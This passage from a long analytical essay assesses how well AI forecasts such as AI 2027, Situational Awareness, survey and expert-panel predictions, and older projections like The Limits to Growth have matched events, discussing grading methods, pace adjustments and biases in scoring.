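The forecasters' scenario was faster than their own median forecasts, so the 65% pace should also be compared with those medians. If the scenario reaches human-level AI in mid-2027, 27 months after publication, then Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028, 39 months after publication, implies a steady pace of 69% of the scenario's. Lifland's median of 2031 implies about 36%. Events in 2025 therefore moved at close to the pace implied by Kokotajlo's median and considerably faster than the pace implied by Lifland's.

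### Using the pace to revise the dates

The AI Futures Project uses the grades to adjust its forecasts, moving the scenario's remaining events later or earlier to match the observed pace.

In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, those figures become 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The table repeats the calculation for other paces that the project has reported.

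| Pace | AI automates coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as written) | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 0.84 | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| 0.58 | April 2028 | January 2030 |

The choice of average therefore moves the first date by almost a year and the second by a year and a half. The project also expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow. Allowing for this moved the 65% estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

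Stretching the whole timeline by one factor assumes that whatever slowed the first year will slow later years equally. At 65% of the predicted pace, for example, the takeoff lasts about 19 months instead of 12 because a software benchmark rose slowly and investors took until October to revalue OpenAI. There is little reason to expect either delay to predict how fast AI will improve once it does the research itself. In February, Kokotajlo expected coding automation in 2029, later than the 65% pace suggested, but he expected superintelligence only about a year after that.

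A reader of Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as two stories, one in which things continue much as normal until early 2027 and another in which AI suddenly takes over most office work. Success with the first story doesn't imply success with the second. The critic who wrote the post similarly argued that people who expect an explosion and people who expect a complicated, gradual transition would make much the same predictions until AI became far more capable. Lifland agreed that there might be no decisive evidence beforehand, but he expected plenty of smaller clues. The critic then softened the claim, saying that the two views don't diverge "much". Either way, accurate predictions for 2025 and 2026 are weak evidence about the takeoff.

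### The second year

When the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise in August 2026, it put the pace at 70–90%, up from 65%. Part of the rise came from changes to the grading rules. The team dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had gone badly, and the late-2025 compute predictions, which had mostly gone well. It also stopped grading the leading Chinese company's compute budget because it lacked data, and scored AI's effect on research separately for public models and internal company models.

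Revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario. By the writer Benjamin Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion in July 2026, so the larger of the two had at least $50 billion. In the scenario, OpenBrain's revenue grows from $18 billion at the end of 2025 to $55 billion at the end of 2026, which would put it at about $33 billion in mid-July if it grew at a steady rate. Valuations had also caught up with the scenario by spring 2026, when Lifland said they were about on trend, at close to $1 trillion.

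Some predictions for 2026 had failed. The largest error was in public awareness of AI, which had not increased in the survey the team had chosen to measure it. The team thought AI was obviously more prominent than a year before and wondered whether it had picked the wrong survey. It may have, but forecasters who change the measure after seeing the result can make almost any prediction look correct. The section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", was also mostly wrong. As far as the team could tell, the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects or made a great effort to obtain more computing power. But the scenario's six-month gap between the best American and Chinese models was close to the seven months the team measured.

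Time horizons are harder to grade than they were in 2025. In a central run of the model behind *AI 2027*, AI completes three-week tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), in April the forecasters reduced their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which suggests that progress was at least keeping up with that path. But the grade depends heavily on which tasks are measured. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, horizons at 50% success are about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check and two or three times shorter on typical work inside AI companies. Horizons on the easy-to-check tasks are therefore 40 to 60 times longer than on typical company work. At one doubling every four months, that gap equals almost two years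 of progress, so a grader could move the scenario's date by that much by choosing different tasks.

The forecasters moved their dates for automated coding back and forth over the same period. The table gives their median dates for when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
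| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Grading *AI 2027* played only a small part in these changes and served Kokotajlo mostly as a check on other methods. The April revision came mainly from faster growth in time horizons and from how well coding agents worked in practice. In August, he estimated the date in three other ways, based on time horizons, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. All three gave similar answers, and he moved the result just one month earlier to account for the 75% pace. The agreement between the three is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs by judgement, and the team acknowledged that it might have leaned unconsciously towards its existing views.

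In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to research speed was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Nine months earlier, much the same quantity had received the worst score in the table. They based the new estimate on METR's report that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI, which Lifland and colleagues converted to a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone (roughly 2^0.8). In August, even Kokotajlo's forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

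This is one very uncertain measurement of one company. METR would not have been surprised by any overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and the same conversion turns that range into 1.2 to 2.4. In *AI 2027*, overall progress at the end of 2026 is about 1.45 times as fast as it would be without AI, so at the low end of the range, events would be behind the scenario instead of ahead of it.

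The forecasters nevertheless brought their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher forward to 2027, though their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all office work would arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes other prominent forecasters who shortened their timelines at the same time, along with many sceptics. Most of the revisions were responses to the same METR report, so they aren't independent confirmation.

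If the November estimate is right, the February correction was in the wrong direction. A reader who had stretched the scenario to fit a 65% pace would have moved coding automation to the end of 2027 and superintelligence to 2029, just before the process that drives the scenario got ahead of the original schedule. The later events haven't happened yet, so nobody can say whether the original dates were better than the corrected ones.

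### Fifty-three predictions and one hacking model

Outsiders have also graded *AI 2027*. The most detailed effort is a website that tracks 53 of the scenario's predictions. AI agents gather the evidence, and the site's creator, who works on AI projects for companies in Hamburg, approves each change of status. The results in spring 2026 were as follows.

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
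| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The creator adds the first three groups together and gets 27 out of 53, or 51%. Without the predictions that nobody can test yet, the figure is 27 out of 44, or 61%. If the "emerging" ones also count as undecided, it is 27 out of 31, or 87%. If only confirmed predictions count as successes, it is 26% of the whole list. Calling a prediction "on track" is itself a forecast, since the event hasn't happened.

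The tracker's creator noticed that predictions about security risks and government were coming true earlier than predictions about capability. The main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown software flaws by itself in 2026, although Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this. In the tracker, this counts as about a year early because the scenario's second major model, Agent-2, has a matching ability in early 2027.

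FutureSearch, whose forecasters had contributed to the original timelines work, matched the same event to a different passage. In the scenario's late 2025, the training that teaches Agent-1 to write code also makes it a good hacker. By that passage, Mythos, announced in April 2026, is several months late. FutureSearch also concluded that Mythos had not yet reached the level of Agent-2. Because the scenario describes several similar models in a row, graders can choose which passage to compare with an event, and here that choice determines whether they judge the forecast too slow or too fast.

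FutureSearch also found some looser parallels. In May 2027 of the scenario, the leading company sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety. In February 2026, the US government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and a federal judge blocked the decision. Both involve suspicion of people who care about safety, but the actor, target and reason differ. FutureSearch acknowledged that it is hard to measure how many details of a story were right or how close they were. It still moved its own forecast for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031, partly because of such parallels.

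### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay from June 2024, is less of a story than *AI 2027* but makes many claims with dates attached. These include human-level AI by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters, and a US government project to build advanced AI. A mid-2026 scorecard of eight of its main predictions listed three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge.

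The grader credited Aschenbrenner with predicting the general growth in AI's abilities, the growth in effective compute, and the rise in investment, which had exceeded his figures. The grader rejected his claim that freely downloadable models would fade while American companies kept their methods secret, because Chinese open models were only three to six months behind the best proprietary ones. One reader objected that this was still a significant lead and investors clearly believed in it. The grader conceded that the claim might be less clearly wrong on a narrow reading, but had deliberately judged it as a careful reader would have understood it in 2024.

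Another scorecard, from March 2026, listed a different prediction as the clearest miss: Aschenbrenner's that AI revenue would reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026. The highest estimate at the time was $60 billion. One reader thought that being off by less than a factor of two wasn't so bad, especially before the deadline. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion, by Todd's count. That meets the prediction if it covers the whole industry, but the combined total doesn't settle whether it was met if it covers a single company.

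Both scorecards relied heavily on AI models to collect and assess the evidence, and the creator of the later one wanted people to visit the website that hosts it. Other scorecards could still copy its list, published in advance, of what would change each grade. For example, the verdict on open models would return to "open" if they fell more than about 18 months behind for two generations in a row. The later scorecard left human-level AI by 2027 undecided, partly because AI had not yet done research from start to finish by itself. That reason has become much weaker since AI began solving famous math problems.

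### Dean's revenue and Epoch AI's theorem

*A 2032 Takeoff Story* forecast that the four largest US AI companies would approach $100 billion in combined yearly revenue in the first half of 2026. The critic on Second Thoughts estimated combined yearly revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic alone at about $60 billion that spring, and it reached $100 billion in July. Dean's figure was therefore about right, and possibly a little low by the middle of the year. He was forecasting less than a year ahead, on a trend already well under way. For revenue to reach $1 trillion in late 2028, as he forecasts, it must keep growing about 2.5-fold a year. Events so far don't test his figures for unemployment or robots.

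In *AI in 2040*, Sevilla and Edelman discussed whether AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis within five years, and one of them said they would not be very surprised if it did. The proof came about 14 months later, in November 2026. The remark was right in that the proof came within five years, but it had no probability attached. "Not very surprised" could mean 10%, which would give a squared error of 0.81, or 40%, which would give 0.36.

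The proof also came early. If the speaker had meant a 30% chance spread evenly over the five years, the chance of a proof within the first 14 months would have been only 7%. AI's progress in mathematics was therefore probably faster than either of them expected, even though their discussion sounded bold at the time. Their scenario as a whole may still be too fast, because robots and economic growth depend on much more than mathematical ability.

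### Who does the grading

The AI Futures Project had an interest in the result because it graded its own forecasts. Its figures don't look especially generous, since it published its spreadsheet, chose the lower of two averages and kept the 17% figure. Its verdicts on the qualitative predictions are easier to question. The scenario puts the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the project estimated a real lead of zero to two months without naming the leader. A reader asked how anyone could grade that. Because the scenario never defined "frequently", the same reader gave "a B- to B" to a prediction about frequently updated models that the project had treated as correct.

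Independent graders bring other problems. Most of them chose *AI 2027* because it had impressed or frightened them, and the creator of the 53-item tracker wanted to persuade people that the changes were urgent. The critic on Second Thoughts was more sceptical but misunderstood the 17% figure and corrected the post after hearing from Kokotajlo and Lifland. Ideally, graders with no stake in the result would agree on the list of predictions before any of the dates arrived and mark them without seeing one another's scores, but nobody has done this for an AI scenario.

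Easy predictions can inflate any of these scores. The project admits that a long passage of *AI 2027* about how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when the scenario came out. Suppose a forecaster gets 90% of easy predictions right and 20% of hard ones. A list with ten of each would score 55%, and a list with 18 easy ones and two hard ones would score 83%, though the forecaster's skill is the same. Detailed stories need many ordinary facts to connect the surprising ones, so they are particularly likely to produce lists of mostly easy predictions. A fair score would compare each result with what a well-informed person expected when the prediction was made.

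Vague writing has a similar effect. A forecast that "AI will become more important" can hardly fail, whereas the prediction of 85% on SWE-bench Verified failed within months. A grader who compared their success rates would wrongly conclude that the vague forecaster was better. The AI scenarios deserve some credit for avoiding the worst of this vagueness. Lifland told Filan that many people discuss an AI takeover without working out what it would look like.

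The most serious problem with treating the 2021 scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, as evidence is probably that people went back to it because it seemed to have come true. Few would spend an hour grading a forgotten essay that had gone wrong. If 50 people had each written a scenario with a 5% chance of looking this good by luck, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of them did. Kokotajlo told Collier about some of the forecasters who were wrong, including people at OpenAI and Anthropic who had expected human-level AI by now.

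*AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* are better evidence in this respect, because both were famous before anyone could check them. *AI 2027* is also Kokotajlo's second scenario, so it partly tests whether he was merely lucky with the first. So far it has been somewhat too fast on most measures, too slow on revenue, and much closer than a forecast of little change would have been. But Kokotajlo used the same method for both scenarios, and both times he believed that AI progress would be fast. In a period of fast progress, anyone with that belief would have scored well, whether or not they wrote a scenario.

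## How forecasts without a story did on the same questions

We can better judge whether the story in *AI 2027* made its forecasts more accurate by comparing them with those of people who forecast the same quantities at about the same time without writing a story. Several hundred people did this for 2025. The grades for *AI 2027* aren't enough by themselves, because nobody knows how hard 2025 was to predict.

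### The AI 2025 survey

In the winter of 2024–25, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 participants, most of whom had found the survey through X or AI Digest's newsletter. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would go extremely badly, such as by causing human extinction. They therefore shared many of the *AI 2027* team's beliefs and are a closer comparison to that team than the general public would be.

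| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering; 1 matches a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (basic computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
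| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) notes that OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to about 72%. Participants who responded after the announcement could start from these higher scores, so they had a much easier task on those two questions.

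The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, though some of the hundreds of individual forecasts were poor. Some participants forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which Epoch AI estimates is the highest the tasks allow. On Cybench, where the median was 20 points too low, some participants didn't extend the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing results that made their models look dangerous.

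Survey participants also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimate was 60% for a higher rating on hacking and 65% for a higher rating on acting autonomously, and both happened. The median was only 30% for a "high" rating on helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that happened too.

The largest error was in the revenue forecasts. The survey gave participants a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total by the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given $19.2 billion, far below the outcome.

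The *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* on Metaculus, a forecasting website, put each of the same questions to between 8 and 15 people. Their medians were more accurate than the larger survey's on Cybench (70%) and OSWorld (71%), but almost identical to them on SWE-bench (89%) and revenue ($16.3 billion). Another small group forecasting without a story therefore made the same two mistakes, probably because it relied on the same trends and starting figures.

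### The items that *AI 2027* also predicted

Only a few of the questions have a counterpart in *AI 2027*, and none of the matches is exact.

| Item | *AI 2027*, published April 2025 | Outcome | AI 2025 survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 65% by mid-2025 | 62% in late September, 70% in early October | 60% by end of 2025 | 72.6% |
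| Annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion for the leading company | About $20 billion | $16 billion for three companies together | $30.4 billion |
| Weapons | Leading model could substantially help terrorists design bioweapons | OpenAI raised its rating to "high" | 30% chance of that rating | The rating rose |

Both forecasts for SWE-bench were too high. *AI 2027* missed by more, although its forecast covered only a few months. On OSWorld, *AI 2027* was a month or two early, according to the scores in *Checking in on AI-2027*, while the survey was 13 points too low. But the *AI 2027* team had newer information. OpenAI's Operator agent had scored 38% by April, while survey participants started from a score of 24.5%. OSWorld's maintainers also replaced the test with a corrected version during the year, so a gap of a few points means little.

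*AI 2027* and the survey forecast nearly the same rate of revenue growth, although *AI 2027*'s revenue figure was about 10% too low and the survey's was almost 50% too low. OpenAI's annualised revenue was around $5.5 billion at the end of 2024, so *AI 2027*'s forecast of $18 billion meant 3.3-fold growth. The survey's median was 3.4 times the starting figure that participants received.

The survey's larger error came partly from that outdated starting figure and partly from the companies it covered. OpenAI's revenue grew about 3.6-fold, close to both forecasts, but the combined revenue of Anthropic and xAI rose from roughly $1 billion to $10 billion. *AI 2027* avoided most of this error by giving a dollar figure only for the leading company. For the industry as a whole, it has revenues tripling in 2025, which was also much too low.

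Some of the people behind *AI 2027* also took the survey. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st, so all three finished in the top tenth without a story. Kokotajlo was 8th of the 138 people who answered before the o3 announcement. All three took the survey only a few months before the scenario came out, however, so working on it may have helped them. The list leaves out Lifland, who chose the scoring method and stayed anonymous, and any colleagues who didn't want their names published.

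A belief in fast progress doesn't seem to explain who did well in the survey. Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates of training costs Kokotajlo had used in 2021, came third in the survey. She reviewed her answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her forecasts had been too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was wrong by almost half, apparently because she had multiplied the same starting figure as everyone else.

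In January 2026, Cotra published medians and ranges for the end of that year. Her median for the 50% time horizon on METR's tasks was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. Her median for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. Two of her figures conflict, even though she wrote no story around them. She called $110 billion a roughly fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times the 2025 figure, and a fivefold increase would have been about $150 billion.

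Both medians soon looked too low. In February, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. By early March, in another post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra guessed that by the end of the year the horizon would pass 100 hours, more than twice the top of the range she had given seven weeks earlier. Revenue reached $100 billion in July, not counting xAI.

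Cotra also listed ten tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of the five easier ones by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance on each of the five harder ones. If those probabilities were right, AI should manage about five of the ten.

Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her scores as of 13 August. AI had finished a Pokémon game, solved every problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and probably managed a simple visual novel. Among the harder tasks, she thought AI had achieved a publishable mathematics paper "in spirit", although people doubted it could write up its own proofs well enough. It was far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, and she couldn't tell whether it could organise a child's birthday party.

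That makes about four of the ten with four and a half months left. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but her final total could still be close to five. A pace and a success rate can give different impressions of the same forecasts, as they did for *AI 2027*. She also noticed her errors within weeks using only a list of dated figures, so early correction doesn't require a story.

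### Experts who expected less

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments). Panel members answer separate questions and don't write scenarios.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most and experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. His own forecast was also too low. When he joined the panel in August 2025, he forecast 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most panel members' forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

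Participants in the AI 2025 survey forecast 40% for the end of 2025. At least seven months later, Todd gave a lower figure, even though his forecast was for the end of 2026. Neither forecast came with a story. The choice of forecasters made far more difference on this question than the difference between *AI 2027* and the survey on any question they share.

Todd thinks his numbers were too low because he averaged the fast trend since 2024 with the slower one before it. He also hadn't realized that moving from 10% to 20% on a benchmark can take no more progress than moving from 2% to 4%. He had corrected both mistakes about trends by the end of 2025 without writing a scenario.

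In spring 2026 the panel was still underestimating AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts expected the 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. By Todd's account, AI had already reached 3 hours in April. The experts' forecast for 2026 implies that the horizon doubles about every seven months. At that rate it would reach 8 hours in autumn 2027, but their median date for 8 hours was 2030. They may have expected a slowdown, or many of them may have answered the two questions separately.

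The institute had found a similar error in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI won gold in July 2025. One surprising event isn't much evidence about a forecaster, but these forecasts erred in the same direction as the later panel's.

Forecasts about mathematics were even further off. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI agents had found to one of the seven. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

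Other collections of forecasts give the opposite impression. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor (2025) graded a dozen public predictions about that year and found that about nine had expected too much. For example, one person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Taylor warns that her sample isn't typical, because people who make striking near-term predictions tend to expect striking progress. How well the 60% forecast did also depends heavily on the scoring rule. A forecast of 1% would score far better for 2025, but the event came about eight months after the deadline, so the forecaster was much closer on the date than the researchers who said 2054.

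The expert panel was asked what share of its members would later choose the "rapid" description of AI progress by 2030 as the best match. The panel's first report presented the answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But someone who was certain that most of the panel would choose a slower description could still answer 23%. A reader pointed out the problem in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), and the institute reworded the report.

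Todd rates *AI 2027* as one of the most accurate forecasts he reviewed, but it underestimated 2026 revenue. It implied $38 billion for the leading company in September, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

### Growth forecasts under three levels of AI progress

Scenario writers differ most from other forecasters on GDP, which benchmarks and revenue don't measure. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports a survey of 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid the experts $100 an hour.

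Respondents first forecast US growth given everything they believed. They then read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030, gave a probability for each, and made a separate growth forecast assuming each one came true. In the slow case, AI does half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate case, it does almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid case, it outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory. A capability counts only if AI matches people on cost and reliability. The descriptions cover only the end of 2030 and don't explain how the world got there.

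| Economists | Probability | Yearly growth, 2025–29 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% |
| All things considered | – | 2.5% |

The overall forecast should be the average of the other three, weighted by their probabilities: 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.5%. It matches, although it didn't have to match exactly because the growth figures are medians across respondents. Karger and colleagues also checked each person's answers for this kind of agreement and for probabilities that didn't add up to 100%. They asked people with conflicting answers to revise them, and dropped some of the unrevised answers. The corrections hardly changed the group results.

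Every group's overall median growth forecast for 2025–29 was about 2.5%, above the roughly 2% in most official and private forecasts. In the rapid case, economists forecast 3.5% growth for 2045–49, superforecasters 4.0%, the public 4.5% and the combined group of AI experts 5.3%. In that case, the US economy would be 25% larger in 2050 than in the economists' overall forecast. By comparison, Sevilla and Edelman expected 10% growth in 2035 from AI that could do every cognitive task, and *AI 2040* has growth of about 50% in 2032.

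### Why similar AI leads to such different growth

Part of the gap for 2030 comes from the wording of the question. The growth figure is an average over 2025–29, while the rapid description applies to the end of 2030, so all five years may come before AI reaches that level. If growth were 2.2% in each of the first four years, it would have to reach 7.7% in the fifth to make the average 3.3%. An economist could expect a sharp acceleration around 2030 and still forecast modest average growth for 2025–29.

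That explanation can't account for 3.5% in the late 2040s, about 15 years after AI can do most jobs as cheaply as people. In their written reasons, the economists most often argued that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and the time it takes to build power stations and data centres. Some expected so many people to stop working that output would suffer. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a shorter account of the study, several doubted that any developed economy could sustain growth above 10%, because none ever has.

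Scenario writers give more weight to feedback. In *AI 2040*, AI and robots build more robots and chips, so each year's output raises the next year's growth. Scenario writers also assume that AI keeps improving after it matches people, whereas a respondent in the study could reasonably take the rapid description as the level at which AI stops improving. Many of the respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs, which is a milder form of the same feedback.

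Slow adoption seems a good reason to expect modest growth by 2030, but a much weaker reason to expect it by 2050. In the rapid case, the economists expected people to use generative AI in 62% of working hours by then. In the price index that Korinek and colleagues use, an economy becomes 25% larger if 11% of its tasks become free. AI-assisted work isn't free, and the economists' overall forecast already includes some gains from AI. Still, 3.5% growth seems to require either very small gains from most uses of AI or large losses elsewhere.

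The scenario writers' figures have a different weakness, which is that they depend on factories, robots and permits multiplying at speeds no large economy has achieved, and the writers have little evidence on how quickly these could grow. US growth of a little over 2% in 2025 doesn't show which side is right, because neither expected AI to affect GDP much so soon.

Karger and colleagues tested whether economists disagree mainly about AI or about economics. They combined the slow and moderate cases into one, compared it with the rapid case, and split the variation in the economists' 2030 growth forecasts by source. Disagreement over the probability of the rapid case accounted for 0.3% of the variation, and disagreement over growth within each of the two cases accounted for 16%. The rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. But the cases are so broad that two people who both accept the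 rapid description may imagine quite different machines, which would appear in this analysis as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that the survey's charts of past growth may have drawn answers towards historical rates.

How people are asked for a forecast can matter as much as who is asked. Karger and colleagues asked US adults for growth directly, and the median was 2.4%, or 3.5% in the rapid case. Korinek and colleagues calculated growth of 5.3% from US adults' answers about AI. The two questions cover slightly different periods, but most of the gap probably comes from breaking the forecast into parts and combining them with a model. Nobody will know which method was closer until 2030.

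### What a fair test would need

These comparisons can't show whether the story made *AI 2027* more or less accurate, because the forecasts also differed in other ways. Its writers spent months on the work, while Todd describes his panel forecasts as rushed. They had newer figures than the survey participants, one of them had worked at OpenAI, and they chose which quantities to predict. They also wrote about the year they thought most likely, while the survey and the panel collected medians. Some of these differences favoured the scenario and others counted against it.

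Random assignment would remove most of these differences, especially if everyone forecast twice. People would answer a list of questions about the next two years, spend two weeks either writing a scenario or researching the questions one by one, and then answer the list again.

Researchers could use the first set of answers to adjust for each person's skill. If people's errors before and after the fortnight had a correlation of 0.9, detecting a 10% difference in average error would take about 60 people in each group, instead of roughly 300 without the adjustment.

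Researchers would also need to grade the scenario's figures separately from the writers' final medians. The scenario might be wrong because it follows one path, even if writing it made its writers better forecasters. Researchers can't separate these two effects for *AI 2027*, because its team didn't publish a full set of medians from before and after the writing.

AI forecasters would make a larger test much cheaper. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots on Metaculus. The professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, too little to distinguish from chance, whereas a year earlier they had led by 20. Researchers could have each bot write scenarios for some questions and not for others, and repeat this across hundreds of topics. The 274 bots in the contest differ more from one another than copies of a single model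 would, though many probably use the same few models. Such a test could produce results within months on questions that resolve quickly, but forecasts of GDP in the 2030s can't be scored until then, whether people or bots make them.

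## The record of older projections with yearly figures

AI scenarios have at most five years of outcomes to be checked against, but some projections from other fields have thirty to fifty. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) used a computer model to project the world economy through the 21st century. *The Year 2000* (1967) described the world 33 years ahead. Energy agencies publish new projections every year for the coming decades, and the American agency also reports how far its past projections were off.

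### The world model of 1972

World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, links population, industry, food, natural resources and pollution, so a change in one affects the others in later years. In its standard run, as the easily extracted resources run out, industry has to use more of its machines for extraction, which leaves fewer for producing food, providing services and replacing worn-out equipment. According to Resilience, a website about sustainability, industrial output starts to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s.

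The book's 12 scenarios were meant to show how such a system behaves, not to predict exact values. The economist Robert Solow objected that World3 has no prices. In a real economy, scarcity makes a resource more expensive, so people use less of it or find a substitute. Other critics claimed that the book had predicted the end of resources by 1990, and dismissed it when that didn't happen. But Herrington (2021) points out in *Update to limits to growth* that every graph in the book puts the reversals after 2000.

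Between 2008 and 2014, Graham Turner repeatedly compared three of the original scenarios with data and found that the standard run fitted best. Herrington then tested four scenarios from a 2004 version of the model. The first is the standard run. The second has twice the resources, and pollution causes the collapse instead. The third adds exceptionally fast technological progress, whose rising costs lead to a moderate decline. In the fourth, the "stabilised world", people also choose smaller families and limit industrial output, and there is no collapse.

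The table shows how far each scenario was above or below the data in the latest year available, which was between 2015 and 2020. Industrial output has two figures because Herrington measured it in two ways.

| | Standard run | Double resources | Fast technology | Stabilised world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | −6% | −5% | −5% | −11% |
| Food per head | −15% | −14% | −12% | −10% |
| Industrial output per head | −11%, +3% | −7%, +13% | −6%, +13% | −9%, +2% |
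| Human welfare | −4% | −2% | −1% | −1% |
| Times closest to the data, out of ten variables | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |

The last row adds up to more than ten because Herrington counted ties for every scenario involved. The scenario that matched best in Turner's comparison came third in Herrington's. New data weren't the only reason for the change, because she also used a newer version of the model and added the scenario with double resources.

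### Matching four futures at once

Any of these four columns would look like a success on its own. After decades, the standard run's population figure was only 6% out, and the figure from the scenario in which civilisation avoids collapse was only 11% out. The scenarios with double resources and fast technology hardly differ from each other in the table. Herrington found that the four scenarios separate much more after 2020.

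Suppose two scenarios seem equally likely, their figures are 10 percentage points apart, and such models are typically off by 20%. If the data match one of them exactly, its probability rises only from 50% to 53%. If the scenarios are two points apart, it stays at 50%. So even if the data match a scenario for decades, we may still be unable to tell whether a collapse is coming.

The direction of change was more informative than the level, and Herrington often had to use rates of change to decide which scenario was closest. In the standard run, industrial output per head had almost stopped growing over the latest five years, while actual output was still rising. Food per head was falling in all four scenarios, but the actual supply rose. Herrington warned that one more year of data could alter the result.

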